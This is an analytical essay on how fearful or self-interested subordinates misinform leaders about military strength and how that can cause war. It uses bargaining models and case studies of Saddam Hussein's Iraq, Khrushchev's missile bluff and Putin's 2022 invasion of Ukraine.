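The agency values a victory 1.5 times as much as the general does. With a middling army, it values a war at 65 (1.5 × 50 − 10) and the best peaceful deal at only 60. So it reports "strong" whether the army is strong or middling, hoping that the general will demand too much. It reports a weak army truthfully because it does not want a war that A is sure to lose.

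The general knows all this, so when she hears "strong" she thinks the army is equally likely to be strong or middling. She can safely demand 60. If she demands 85, there is a half chance that B gives in and a half chance of a war, which is worth 40 to her. Her average payoff from demanding 85 is therefore 62.5, so she takes the gamble, and war breaks out whenever the army is middling, which is a third of all cases. An agency that shared her values would tell her the truth, and there would be no wars.

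The leader discounts the agency's report exactly as she should, and her estimate of her chances is right on average. With a middling army she overestimates them by only 12.5 points, less than the combined war costs of 20, so there are still deals that both sides would prefer to war. She gambles because she can't tell from the agency's report when she can get more.

In Davis's model, the agency misreports because it wants to fight, so the model fits hawkish officials better than flatterers. A colonel who exaggerates to win promotion may dread a war because it would expose him. That would give him some reason to speak up before it began, but he would have to admit that his earlier reports were false. The model does not estimate how often either kind of official causes a war. Davis also suggests that a leader may be right to ignore officials whose aims differ from the leader's. He gives Donald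 Trump's first administration as an example, but calls it speculative.

### When a leader gains by not knowing

Opponents may believe threats from a misinformed leader that they would dismiss from a better-informed one, which gives her an advantage. Lindsey (2016), in *Essays on Information and Conflict*, calls this "compellence through ignorance". His example is the 1994 crisis over North Korea's nuclear programme. American officials were sure that North Korea would lose a war, but feared that its leaders did not know this, because the people who briefed them were too frightened to tell them. The crisis ended when North Korea agreed to freeze its nuclear activity in return for two reactors worth $4–5 billion.

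Lindsey thinks that the United States would not have had to offer anything if it had been confident that North Korea's leaders understood the military balance. This seems too strong. The Americans got a nuclear freeze in return, and even a war they were certain to win would have killed or wounded tens of thousands of their troops. Their fear that North Korea's leaders misjudged the balance is also weak evidence of what those leaders believed. But it could well have led the United States to offer more.

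Lindsey's mathematical model shows why a leader might even choose to stay ignorant. In an invented example, a general thinks she has a 70 per cent chance of winning a short war, a 10 per cent chance of losing one, and a 20 per cent chance of a long war that would ruin both sides. After costs, winning a short war would leave her better off by half of what she is demanding from her neighbour, and losing one would leave her worse off by the same amount. The neighbour would also be worse off by that amount if it lost a short war. The neighbour knows which kind of war it would be.

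If the leader has her army checked, and the neighbour knows it, the neighbour gives in only in the 70 cases out of 100 in which she would win a short war. It resists in the other 30 because it knows she will back down, so there is never a war. If she does not check, the neighbour can no longer count on her backing down, so it also gives in when the war would be long, which is 20 cases. It resists in the 10 cases in which she would lose a short war and in about 10 of the 70 in which she would win one. When it resists, she attacks about two-thirds of the time. The neighbour therefore gives in 80 times instead of 70, but there are also about 13 wars, half of which she wins.

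A general who started out pessimistic could not bluff successfully, because the neighbour would expect her to back down and would always resist. She might as well find out the truth. Leaders therefore have a reason to keep investigating after bad news and to stop after good news, which is dangerous because false good news then goes unchecked.

Lindsey sees this pattern in the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. An older American plan called for more than 400,000 troops and an occupation of up to ten years. Defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld asked for a new plan and said he did not see why it should need more than 125,000. By August 2002 the planners expected to have only 25,000 troops in Iraq two years after the invasion. A later study by the RAND Corporation found nobody in the administration had seriously challenged its optimistic assumptions about postwar conditions. Lindsey thinks officials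 deliberately stopped looking, because a credible threat might remove Saddam Hussein without a fight. The facts fit that account, but they also fit ordinary wishful thinking, or planners who had heard which number Rumsfeld preferred.

In Lindsey's model, the neighbour can see whether the general has checked her army. In *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026), a country can instead pay to learn its own strength in secret, perhaps by holding an exercise, and its opponent then makes an offer without knowing whether it has done so. If learning costs too much, the country never learns, the opponent offers just enough to satisfy a country of average strength, and there is peace. If learning is cheap, the country always learns, and fights if it turns out to be stronger than the offer allows for. War is most likely when the cost is moderate, because the opponent then can't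 tell whether the country is informed and may make an offer that an uninformed country rejects.

When everyone knows that a leader does not know her own country's strength, the result is peace in Gibilisco and colleagues' model, but her ignorance leads to wars in Lindsey's. The difference is that the opponent in Lindsey's model knows the country's strength, as in Davis's model, while the opponent in Gibilisco and colleagues' model does not. A leader's ignorance of her own army seems to be most dangerous when the other side knows more about it than she does.

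### Deterrence by doubt

A ruler without a weapon may be able to discourage attackers just by refusing to let anyone check for one. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) describes a 1992 model by the economist Joel Sobel in which each country's strength is fixed. In the model, doubt about strength benefits weak countries because it keeps strong ones from taking advantage of them, which is why strong countries dislike it.

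Suppose a big power would gain 2 by attacking an unarmed country and lose 6 by attacking an armed one. It should attack only if it thinks the chance that the country is armed is below 25 per cent. If 30 out of every 100 countries that refuse inspection are armed, it should attack none of them, so the 70 unarmed countries are safe too. If hardly any were armed, the big power would attack them all.

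In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a small country can try to acquire weapons, and it can refuse inspection. If inspections always revealed the truth, an unarmed country would be exposed to any big power that preys on the weak, so it would try to arm itself. If the big power can't tell whether the country is armed, the country already has some protection and less reason to pay for weapons. Refusing inspection can therefore take the place of a weapons programme. If weapons are fairly expensive, the big power may also be better off not knowing, because the small country is less likely to arm.

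Colonels with good test scores reveal them and so expose everybody else, but armed countries in this model may keep quiet about their weapons. The big power worries about reckless rulers who might share weapons with terrorists, and a ruler who reveals a weapon could look like one of those rulers. A North Korean vice minister once told visiting American scientists that the United States might act against his country if they reported that it had nuclear weapons.

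Ambiguity can also bring on an attack. Some leaders would leave a country alone if they had seen its weapons but will attack if they only suspect it has them, so an armed country may suffer a war that an inspection would have prevented. Baliga and Sjöström also mention a leader who does not want to attack an unarmed country but would attack an armed one because she fears its ruler. If an unarmed ruler refuses inspection to make her believe he has weapons, she may therefore attack to remove them. A ruler who faces both predatory and frightened opponents, as Saddam Hussein arguably did, cannot reassure the frightened ones without encouraging the predatory ones.

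In one version of the model, the big power can demand inspections before deciding whether to attack. The leaders who do so are those who will attack only if the inspectors find no weapons. Leaders who would attack regardless, or not at all, have no use for the information and would rather not give the small country a reason to arm. A small country that receives the demand therefore tries to get weapons.

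All this assumes that the ruler knows whether he has a working weapon. If his scientists have falsely told him that he does, he may refuse inspection just as an armed ruler would, and so turn away the inspectors, who are the people most likely to tell him the truth.

### Khrushchev's missiles

Nikita Khrushchev knowingly bluffed about Soviet missile strength from 1957 to 1961. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, two months after testing an intercontinental missile. Khrushchev then talked as though Soviet factories were producing intercontinental missiles in large numbers, when his forces had only a handful ready to fire. Foreigners could not inspect Soviet bases to check his claims, and American politicians argued about a "missile gap" until satellite photographs showed that the United States was ahead. The American government said so publicly in October 1961.

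Historians generally think Khrushchev exaggerated his missile force deliberately. Long-range missiles then needed huge launch sites, and the Soviet Union had very few of these, so subordinates could hardly have persuaded him that he had hundreds of missiles. In 1962 he secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, which makes more sense if he knew he was short of long-range ones. The Soviet Union had purportedly tried a similar trick by flying the same fighters past a parade twice, though the online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* offers this only as a story.

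The bluff may have made the United States more cautious for a while, but it also gave Americans a reason to build more missiles. Baliga and Sjöström's model leaves out this drawback because the big power in the model is already armed.

### What a public claim does to later reports

Once a leader has publicly claimed that a weapon works, a subordinate who reports that it doesn't is contradicting her as well as bringing bad news. In Prendergast's model, a subordinate shifts his report toward his supervisor's opinion once he learns it, and a public speech tells every officer that opinion at the same time. Suppose a general announces that the army's new radios work in the hills, although she knows that they often fail. A year later she may have a thick file of reports that say they work. She, or more likely a successor who inherits the file without having heard the original doubts, could then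 repeat the bluff without knowing it is one.

This is an inference from Prendergast's model and the research on bad news, and nobody seems to have tested it directly. A researcher could compare internal reports on a weapon from before and after a leader praised it, using reports on weapons the leader never mentioned as a control.

Filtered reports should distort a leader's judgement most when she most wants opponents to believe her. As Fearon explains, she can make a claim more credible abroad by staking her reputation on it at home. But then she has more to lose if the claim turns out to be false, and an officer who tells her it is false has more to fear.

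### Why doesn't the leader learn from the opponent's refusal?

If a general demands 60 per cent of a territory and her neighbour refuses, the neighbour seems to think that it would do better by fighting, so it may know something about her army that she does not. Fearon mentions a result by the mathematician Robert Aumann that makes this objection precise. Rational people cannot "agree to disagree", meaning that they cannot hold different estimates while openly knowing each other's estimates and rationality. If the general and her neighbour were rational and knew each other's honest estimates, they should end up agreeing about who would win, and could then find a deal.

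A general who makes a demand of a neighbour does not know the neighbour's honest estimate of her army's strength. The neighbour might refuse even if her army were strong, in the hope that she would settle for less. Suppose the general wrongly trusts her staff and is 94 per cent sure that her army is strong. If the neighbour always refuses when her army is weak, and refuses 60 per cent of the time when it is strong, a refusal should lower her confidence only to about 90 per cent.

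A neighbour can't easily talk a leader out of a false picture of her own strength. In Fearon's model, when one side can announce what it would fight for and loses nothing by lying, the announcement generally doesn't change what the other side demands. On 18 July 1914, Germany's foreign secretary predicted "some blustering" from the Russians. Three days later, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia, but the warning had little effect. The Germans were wrong about Russia's willingness to fight rather than about their own army, but a leader with a false picture of her army can dismiss a warning in the same way.

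The leader can also put a neighbour's refusal down to stubbornness, because a neighbour that cares little about the costs of war will resist even a strong army. The neighbour may prefer not to correct her, because if it told her which of her brigades could not march, she could repair their vehicles and look for the spy who had found this out.

A neighbour that mobilises gives her much better evidence. If it would mobilise against a strong army only 5 per cent of the time, but always against a weak one, her confidence should fall from 94 per cent to about 44. A sensible general would then ask her staff to check the brigades again. But the same staff reported nine, and they would have to retract that figure with a hostile army on the border.

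## Who was deceived about Iraq's weapons and army?

In December 2002, as American troops gathered near Iraq, some commanders of the Republican Guard, the country's best-equipped force, decided to tell the dictator Saddam Hussein how unready their units were. Just before the meeting, his personal secretary told them, "You must make him happy," and they lied to him again. One of Saddam's generals told this story after the March 2003 invasion ended Saddam's rule, and U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006) recounts it.

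Iraq is the best-documented case of a misinformed dictator, because the invaders captured Saddam Hussein's files and many of his ministers and generals. For the *Iraqi Perspectives Project*, Kevin Woods and a small team spent two years on thousands of documents and dozens of interviews. The Iraq Survey Group, the CIA's team that searched for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, questioned many of the same people and published its findings in 2004. About 2,000 hours of recordings of Saddam's meetings also survive. The journalist Steve Coll used these recordings and more than a hundred interviews for his book *The Achilles Trap*, according to a review in the CIA's journal (Geary 2024).

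The prisoners had good reason to blame Saddam, and they also blamed one another. His secretary said Saddam did not know how weak the army was, while others said the secretary had helped to deceive him. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, called the people who ran weapons development liars. Their chief said university professors had exaggerated their results to win Saddam's favour. Many of the best stories come from one general, Raad Hamdani, who usually describes himself as the one who spoke up. Readers can't check many of the other interviews, because the study cites them only as classified reports with a date.

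Saddam preferred to give important orders aloud, and the Iraq Survey Group never found the government's policy files on security, though it did find ashes in government offices. So the lack of a written order about weapons is weak evidence that he never gave one.

### Good news about the army

In 1982, when Iraq's war with Iran was going badly, Saddam asked his ministers for candid advice. The health minister suggested that he step down until there was peace. Saddam had him killed and sent the dismembered body to the minister's wife. The other ministers then agreed unanimously that Saddam should stay, according to Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, who was related to the health minister and later ran the Military Industrialization Commission, the state's arms developer.

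Later critics were usually punished less severely. A brigadier spent over a year in prison for suggesting that American tanks might be better than Iraqi ones. In September 1990, a month after Iraq invaded Kuwait, army chief of staff Nizar al-Khazraji told Saddam that Iraq would lose a war with the United States. Saddam ended the meeting before Khazraji had finished and later dismissed him.

Hamdani says he told a military conference in December 1995 that American aircraft would destroy any large armoured force Iraq built. He wanted light infantry instead, which could fight a guerrilla war. Saddam replied that if Hamdani were right, the officers in the hall would all have died in the 1991 Gulf War, and since they were alive, Iraq had won. The other speakers had planned to say something similar but changed their talks. Two days later, the air force was due to report that it would be finished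 by the end of 1996 for lack of parts and training, but it reported instead that it would be stronger by then.

Saddam mocked Hamdani for thinking like an American but later gave him command of a corps. Woods and his colleagues suspect that Saddam's anger was mostly for show, because he also ordered studies of how other countries had fought the Americans. He may have wanted to know more than his officers dared to tell him. They had seen him ridicule Hamdani and knew what had happened to the health minister, and they could not tell how he would react to bad news.

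A former official told the *Iraqi Perspectives Project* how Saddam's son Qusay hid a failed vehicle test from him. In late 2000, Saddam heard that about seventy military vehicles could not move, and he told Qusay to deal with it. Mechanics took the money for repairs and presented seventy clean, freshly painted vehicles. The vehicles passed a first inspection, but at a second one the drivers had to move them across the yard, and none would start. Qusay did not tell Saddam, because he had already told him that the vehicles worked.

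These are all recollections, but some records from the time are similar. Shortly before the 2003 war, the defence minister reported to Saddam that an exercise called Golden Falcon had been the army's widest and most successful. His report is full of praise for God and the leader. U.S. Joint Forces Command found no sign that the two corps involved had carried out any significant manoeuvres. In a recorded review of the 1991 war, the commander of the Republican Guard boasted that his men had dispersed so well that American nuclear-tipped Pershing missiles would have been useless. The Americans had not brought any Pershing missiles, and the dispersed Iraqi units had been easy targets for American tanks.

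The Military Industrialization Commission, which developed weapons, listed more than 170 research projects for 2002–2003. One senior official said that its leaders agreed to build weapons they knew Iraq could not make, and faked plans and designs when Saddam asked about progress. The navy asked the commission for boats and missiles. It got the missile launchers, but the missiles were late. After two years it still had no boats, and the war began in the third year.

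Saddam also let inventors approach him directly. They mostly brought him more good news, rather than the bad news that officials might hide. In January 2000, a retired scientist won his support for a drone that Huwaysh opposed, but the project never got beyond two prototypes. In late 2002, Saddam ordered the commission to give a young hacker whatever he needed to infect American satellites with a computer virus.

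According to the Iraq Survey Group, Saddam knew that his subordinates tended to lie. During the war with Iran he had checked their claims by visiting units and asking pointed questions. By 1998 he seldom did so, mainly because he feared assassination; attackers had seriously wounded his son Uday in December 1996. His precautions also cut him off from people who could have told him which reports were false. He said that he had used a telephone only twice since 1990, for fear that the Americans would trace him, and his vice president sometimes needed three days to reach him.

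### What Saddam expected from an invasion

Saddam did not think the Americans would come to Baghdad. He expected France and Russia, which had large contracts in Iraq, to prevent a war. If they failed, he expected bombing and perhaps small attacks near the borders, because he thought the United States could not bear many casualties. If it did invade in force, he believed Iraqi soldiers would inflict enough losses to make it stop. At worst, he thought, he might lose the south for a time.

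Only Saddam's hope of stopping the Americans on the ground depended much on the condition of his army. He based his opinion of American resolve on what he had seen for himself. The United States had left Vietnam after 58,000 deaths and Somalia after 19, and in 1991 it had halted without overthrowing him. He did not ask experts to test this opinion. In autumn 1990, he told his advisers that he had forbidden the intelligence services to analyse America from press reports, because that was his own speciality.

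Saddam also knew more about his forces' weaknesses than the stories of constant lying suggest. Two months before the war, he decided that the air force would not fight, apparently because its aircraft would be worse than useless against the Americans. Crews hid them in palm groves and buried some in the sand. But he thought that wars depended mainly on soldiers' willingness to die, so an honest count of broken tanks might not have worried him. He cared most about morale, which is much harder to test than a vehicle, and his units always reported theirs as "good" or "very good".

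The prisoners disagreed about what other Iraqis had expected. The director of military intelligence said that outside Saddam's inner circle, most well-informed Iraqis secretly thought the war would end in occupation. The army's chief of staff said that no Iraqi leader had thought the Americans would reach Baghdad. Hindsight may have distorted the intelligence director's memory, and the chief of staff had reason to excuse the army's poor preparation.

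There is better evidence that Saddam misjudged the war once it had begun. On 30 March 2003, his secretary had the foreign minister tell France and Russia that Iraq was winning and would accept only an unconditional American withdrawal. American tanks were then a hundred miles south of Baghdad, refuelling for the final advance. In the first ten days of the war, Iraq had also asked France, Russia and China not to support a ceasefire. A ruler who knew he was losing would have wanted one, so the message was probably not a bluff. Commanders at the front were reporting one success after another. Some gloomy reports reached Saddam and Qusay, who ignored them or thought them exaggerated.

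### The weapons Iraq no longer had

Many of Saddam's own officials thought he had chemical, biological or nuclear weapons when he did not. Iraq had used poison gas against Iranian troops and Iraqi Kurds in the 1980s. After the 1991 war, the United Nations sent inspectors to make sure Iraq disarmed, and kept economic sanctions in place meanwhile. The Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*, a notice for a seminar by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, explains that Iraq secretly destroyed its weapons in the summer of 1991 and soon disbanded the programmes. But for years afterwards, its officials behaved as if they were hiding something.

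There are three main explanations, and they differ over who misled whom.

| Explanation | Saddam believed | Who misled whom | Why inspectors met obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| His scientists deceived him | Iraq had weapons, or soon would | scientists misled Saddam | Saddam was protecting weapons he thought were real |
| He kept his officials in the dark | Iraq had none | Saddam misled his officials | Saddam ordered it, or officials guessed that he wanted it |
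| He could not make officials disclose | Iraq had none | officials withheld information despite his orders | officials feared the consequences of telling the truth |

David Kay, who led the Iraq Survey Group until January 2004, suggested that scientists had taken Saddam's money for imaginary weapons programmes. The faked designs at the Military Industrialization Commission make this believable. But if Saddam had thought he already had such weapons, he would probably have told his closest colleagues. His cousin Ali Hassan al-Majid, known as "Chemical Ali" for gassing Kurds, recalled that when members of the Revolutionary Command Council, Iraq's highest governing body, asked Saddam about the weapons, he said Iraq had none. So the fakes may have misled him about what Iraq could build later, but probably not about what it already had.

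The Iraq Survey Group concluded in 2004 that Saddam ran weapons policy himself. He consulted a few people, kept each from knowing what the others knew, and left almost nothing in writing after the 1980s. This secrecy would explain why his own generals were wrong about the weapons. According to the journalists Michael Gordon and Bernard Trainor, his top commanders were stunned when he told them in December 2002 that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, because they had been counting on poison gas or germs to defend the country. Geary reports Coll's finding that months before the invasion, even members of the inner circle did not know, or did not believe, that the weapons were gone. A foreign spy among those generals could have sincerely reported that Iraq still had them.

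Some senior Iraqi officials still thought months after the war that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction. They told interviewers that Iraq had used such weapons before and might need them against Iran, and that the government was so secretive that another unit could have had them. At least one was also impressed by how certain the CIA seemed.

Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, adds that Saddam had trouble making his subordinates cooperate with the inspectors. The dilemma was how much to reveal. New admissions made the United Nations less likely to lift sanctions, perhaps because each one showed that Iraq had lied before, but continued denial also kept the sanctions in place. In August 1995, Saddam ordered full cooperation, but officials kept acting as though they had something to hide.

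Suppose a factory manager is ordered to cooperate with inspectors after years of orders to conceal. If he shows them everything and Saddam secretly wanted him to hide it, he may be shot. If he hides something and the order was sincere, he may be reprimanded. If being shot is ten times as bad for him as a reprimand, he should cooperate only if he is more than about 91 per cent (10/11) sure that Saddam means it. Real managers were probably even more cautious, since few people would consider death only ten times worse than a reprimand.

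The Iraq Survey Group describes a similar case, in which staff at the Military Industrialization Commission did not believe that Saddam had stopped withholding information from the inspectors. In early 2003, Vice President Taha Yassin Ramadan had to speak to a mass meeting for three hours to persuade them. He also said that factory managers had blocked inspectors because they thought Saddam wanted them to. Ramadan was in charge of dealing with the inspectors, so it suited him to blame the managers, but Huwaysh also described the speech.

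Iraqi attempts to comply could also look like concealment. In 2002, the Americans intercepted a conversation in which two Republican Guard commanders discussed an order to remove the words "nerve agents" from radio instructions. The commanders were apparently getting rid of leftovers from the old programme, but they seemed to foreign listeners to be hiding a current one.

The Iraq Survey Group and Braut-Hegghammer could both be right. Saddam could keep a secret by giving spoken orders to a few people, but then nobody else could check whether a new order was real. Still, disobedient officials can't explain all the obstruction, because Saddam ordered some of it himself. Duelfer, who took over the Iraq Survey Group from Kay, writes in *BOOK REVIEW*, a review of Coll's book, that Saddam restricted the inspectors largely because he saw them as a threat to his personal safety. This fear had some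 basis, since the United States was trying to organise a coup at the time. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence agencies had used the inspections to spy on Iraq.

### Was he bluffing to deter Iran?

A popular explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he was still dangerous. *Beware of Dog*, an article in a student journal, argues from his FBI interrogations that he falsely claimed to have the weapons. But Iraq officially denied having them, so if he was bluffing, he did it by leaving room for doubt, as the unarmed country in Baliga and Sjöström's model does when it refuses inspection.

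The best evidence for the explanation comes from Saddam himself. He told the FBI that he worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react if he kept the inspectors out. He told the Iraq Survey Group that he had written his June 2000 speech, in which he said Iraq could not give up its strategic weapons if its neighbours kept theirs, to influence both Iran and the United Nations. Other officials confirmed that he regarded Iran as the main foreign threat, since it was the only regional power that could occupy Iraq.

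But Saddam gave these explanations in captivity, when he had good reason to present himself as a statesman who had protected Iraq from Iran rather than a ruler who had lost his country over weapons that did not exist. The speech is better evidence because it dates from before the war, but its intended audience is less clear, and the threat to keep weapons could also have been a bargaining position with the United Nations.

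In the one private conversation in which Saddam reportedly gave a reason for leaving doubt about his weapons, he named Israel rather than Iran. When a colleague at the meeting that Majid described suggested removing all doubt, Saddam refused, saying that this might encourage Israel to attack. Majid was also a prisoner when he recalled this, but he had less to gain from naming Israel than Saddam had from naming Iran. U.S. Joint Forces Command also quotes a recording from April 1990 in which Saddam told the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat that he would not hesitate to use chemical weapons against Israel. He had chemical weapons then, so the recording shows how he thought they could be useful but can't show that he later bluffed.

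The obstruction alone does not show whether Saddam wanted to keep Iran guessing about his weapons or feared assassination. The first motive would have led him to keep inspectors away from weapons factories and their records, and the second to keep them away from his palaces and bodyguards. The fiercest disputes of the late 1990s were about the palaces and the security services, which suggests that he was mainly worried about his safety. But the inspectors suspected the security services of hiding weapons, so obstruction there would have kept Iran guessing too. In late 2002, he let the inspectors in to avoid giving President Bush an excuse for war, although Iran was no less of a threat than before. He may have decided that the United States was now more dangerous.

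Coll's book helps explain the bluff. According to Stars and Stripes (2024), he writes that Saddam thought the CIA was good enough to see through it. Duelfer takes the same point from the book and adds that Saddam thought American claims about his weapons were lies meant to keep the sanctions in place. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) had already said that Saddam thought the Americans must know the truth, but Coll could draw on the recordings. If Saddam believed this, he could have left Iran and Israel in doubt without expecting to fool the Americans. He would also have had a reason unrelated to Iran for obstructing the inspectors, because he would have seen little point in proving to the Americans what he thought they already knew.

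War on the Rocks' *The Icarus Trap* calls Coll's book the best version so far of the argument that the two sides went to war because they misread each other. But the book relies heavily on oral history, and Geary warns of bad memories and score-settling. There is therefore decent evidence that Saddam valued some doubt about his weapons, but rather less evidence that he maintained that doubt mainly with Iran in mind.

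Coll also found that Saddam considered whether the Americans were right and somebody in Iraq had hidden weapons without telling him. As far as anyone knows, nobody had. But Saddam had spent two decades frightening people out of giving him bad news, so he could not be sure they would have told him.

### How well does the theory fit Iraq?

Evidence from Iraq strongly supports the idea that fear leads subordinates to filter reports. Prisoners who otherwise blamed one another agreed that this happened, and documents from the time confirm their accounts. When the Iraq Survey Group asked Majid how Saddam treated people who brought him bad news, he replied, "I don't know." The investigators concluded that Majid had never seen anyone bring Saddam bad news.

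Saddam's advisers also appear to have tried to guess his opinion, as in Prendergast's model. From 1996, Saddam referred foreign-policy questions to a committee of four. Aziz, who sat on it, said the other three usually argued for whatever they thought Saddam wanted. He was describing his rivals, but the Iraq Survey Group says such committees commonly spent their time guessing Saddam's preference.

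The evidence that Saddam chose loyal people over able ones is also good. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Saddam's Delusions*, a summary of the American study, describes Saddam's cousin Barzan Abd al-Ghafur, who commanded the Special Republican Guard, the only force allowed into Baghdad. Barzan spent most of the war in hiding. Another general said that, besides being family, Barzan was qualified because he was not intelligent enough to threaten the regime or brave enough to join anyone else's plot. This is a colleague's insult, but it is close to Egorov and Sonin's account of why a frightened ruler might want a mediocre adviser.

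Saddam's fear of a coup made reports about the army less reliable and also weakened the army. He restricted training, kept neighbouring units from coordinating their plans, and denied the army maps of Baghdad. He would have learned from an accurate report that his orders had partly caused the army's poor condition. He might have kept those orders anyway, since he thought a coup was more likely than an American march on the capital.

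It is much harder to show that filtered reports led to the war of 2003. Aziz thought they did, because the army's lies about its readiness made Saddam overestimate his ability to deter an attack. But the United States started that war, and Saddam had already destroyed the weapons it wanted him to give up. Better reports might have persuaded him to prove this sooner. By March 2003, however, President Bush was demanding that Saddam leave Iraq, and Saddam had killed so many rivals that he could expect little safety abroad.

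Saddam had much more control over events in 1990, when he could still have withdrawn from Kuwait. Other officers were too frightened to suggest withdrawal before the American deadline in January 1991, but Khazraji had submitted two reports on the danger and told Saddam to his face that Iraq would lose. Saddam had an accurate estimate of his army's chances four months before the fighting began, but he kept his troops in Kuwait.

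## Are dictators worse informed than elected leaders?

A fair comparison of dictators and elected leaders has to allow for differences in the evidence. Historians can read Saddam Hussein's files because a foreign army captured them, but they don't have Vladimir Putin's. They have to infer what he heard before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 from leaks, captured orders and the behaviour of his army. American courts, inspectors and journalists have published a great deal about what presidents heard.

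### What Putin heard about Ukraine and his army

Russia's leaders sincerely expected to win quickly. On 26 February 2022, two days into the invasion, the state news agency RIA Novosti published an article celebrating Ukraine's return to Russia, then deleted it. Riot police drove towards Kyiv with the leading columns, although they would have been useful only after the city surrendered. Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues (2022), in *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine*, found that Russian planners allowed ten days for the invasion and expected annexation by August. Zabrodskyi is a Ukrainian general and may not be impartial, but the riot police and the deleted article also suggest that Russia expected a quick victory. A government that was only bluffing would have had no reason to prepare for an occupation.

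It is less clear who gave Putin this idea. In December 2021 his defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, told him at a public meeting that 71.2 per cent of the armed forces' equipment was modern. The figure may well have been accurate, but it measured what the ministry had bought, not whether the equipment worked or the crews could use it. Kofman and Lee (2022) argue in *Not Built for Purpose* that the army's design was also a problem. The army kept units below full strength in peacetime and relied on mobilisation to fill them, but Putin attacked without mobilising, so many units crossed the border short of infantry. The peacetime staffing rules were official policy, so nobody had to hide them from Putin, but he did need someone to tell him what they meant for an invasion.

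There is more evidence of bad reporting about Ukrainian resistance. In August 2022 the Washington Post reported that the FSB, Russia's security service, had prepared for a friendly government in Kyiv and arranged flats there for its officers. The FSB also had polls, including one from April 2021 in which 84 per cent of Ukrainians said they would regard a further Russian advance as an occupation, and 2 per cent as a liberation. If the FSB told Putin that Ukrainians would hardly resist, it contradicted some of its own evidence. But the Post relied heavily on material from Ukrainian and Western security services, and none of the FSB's briefings to Putin has become public.

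On 30 March 2022 a White House spokeswoman, summarising newly declassified American intelligence, said that Putin's advisers were misinforming him about how badly his army was doing and how much sanctions were hurting the economy, because they were too afraid to tell him the truth. An American official added that Putin had not known that conscripts were fighting and dying in Ukraine. The claim about conscripts can be partly checked against public statements. On 8 March Putin said that no conscripts were taking part, and the next day his defence ministry admitted that some were and that Ukraine had captured several. He may have believed what he said, but he may also have been trying to calm the conscripts' mothers, since he said it in a message for International Women's Day.

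The American claim was about reports during the war, so it does not show that bad reports caused the invasion. American officials also said Putin felt misled, which means he had by then learned at least part of the truth. The United States published no evidence for the claim, and it had an interest in making Putin and his generals distrust each other. A day later, President Biden said there were signs that Putin had dismissed or detained some advisers, but admitted the United States did not have much hard evidence.

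Reports of punishment are no better supported. An opinion article for CEPA, a research institute in Washington, says that a senior Russian intelligence officer spent time in Moscow's Lefortovo prison after the rosy forecasts. The exiled journalist Andrei Soldatov had earlier reported this about Sergei Beseda, who ran the FSB branch responsible for Ukraine. But Beseda represented Russia in talks with the Americans in Saudi Arabia in March 2025, and he would be a surprising choice if Putin blamed him for the disaster.

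Later events show more clearly what Russian officers gain and lose by their reports. In July 2023 Major General Ivan Popov, who commanded an army in southern Ukraine, lost his post after complaining to his superiors about heavy losses from Ukrainian artillery. In a recording released by a member of parliament, Popov said he had to choose between telling his superiors what they wanted to hear and describing things as they were. A court later sentenced him to five years in prison for fraud, which he denied. In November 2025 the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, told Putin on camera that Russian troops had taken the town of Kupiansk. Three weeks later Ukraine's president filmed himself at the entrance to the town, and Ukrainian troops were retaking much of it. Gerasimov's officers may have deceived him, or he may have been performing for the cameras, but a lower-ranking officer would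 have found it hard to correct him afterwards.

### Other explanations for the invasion

Putin may not have needed anyone to persuade him that an invasion would succeed. In July 2021 he published a long essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, and a man who believed this might well expect little resistance. Better advice was also available in the Russian press. On 3 February 2022 Mikhail Khodaryonok, a retired colonel who had served on the general staff, warned in a military weekly that Ukrainians would fight and that Russia did not have enough precision weapons to win quickly. Egorov and Sonin cite research that found Putin ignored public and private advice from military and foreign-policy experts unless it supported the war. The essay is good evidence of his convictions, but an honest report on the army could still have changed his mind about whether an invasion would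 work.

Secrecy probably did a lot of damage too. Zabrodskyi and colleagues found that even senior people on the general staff learned of the invasion only days before it, and many units received their orders only hours before. The secrecy helped to surprise Ukraine, but it also meant that nobody asked the people who could have said that the fuel, maps or radios were inadequate, so they had no need to lie to Putin. Captured orders and the confusion of the first days support this explanation well. It accounts better for the poor execution of the plan than for Putin's decision to attack, although a wider circle of planners might have found some of the faults in time.

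Foreign analysts made much the same mistake, although they had no reason to fear Putin. In early February 2022, according to press reports, America's most senior general told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency later admitted that he had wrongly doubted Ukraine's will to fight. *The Russia-Ukraine War: A Study in Analytic Failure* (2024), by Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien, traces the mistake through the work of prominent Western experts. So even an honest Russian staff might have predicted an easy victory. But the foreign analysts had to rely on outside evidence, such as satellite photographs of tanks, while somebody in Russia had seen the condition of the tyres and ration packs.

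The best-supported claim is that Putin badly overestimated his chances. There is moderate evidence that his intelligence service encouraged him. The claim that his generals lied to him about the army before the war rests mostly on how the army performed.

Egorov and Sonin call the evidence of botched intelligence "anecdotal", though they think there is a great deal of it. They also mention that Putin relied more and more on old acquaintances and gave high government posts to as many as seven former bodyguards. This fits their theory of frightened rulers and mediocre advisers, but it is better evidence of whom he trusted than of what those people told him.

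### Corruption and purges in China's army

China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its leader, Xi Jinping, has had few chances to check whether reports about his military are true. His most serious doubts seem to concern the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, including most of its nuclear ones.

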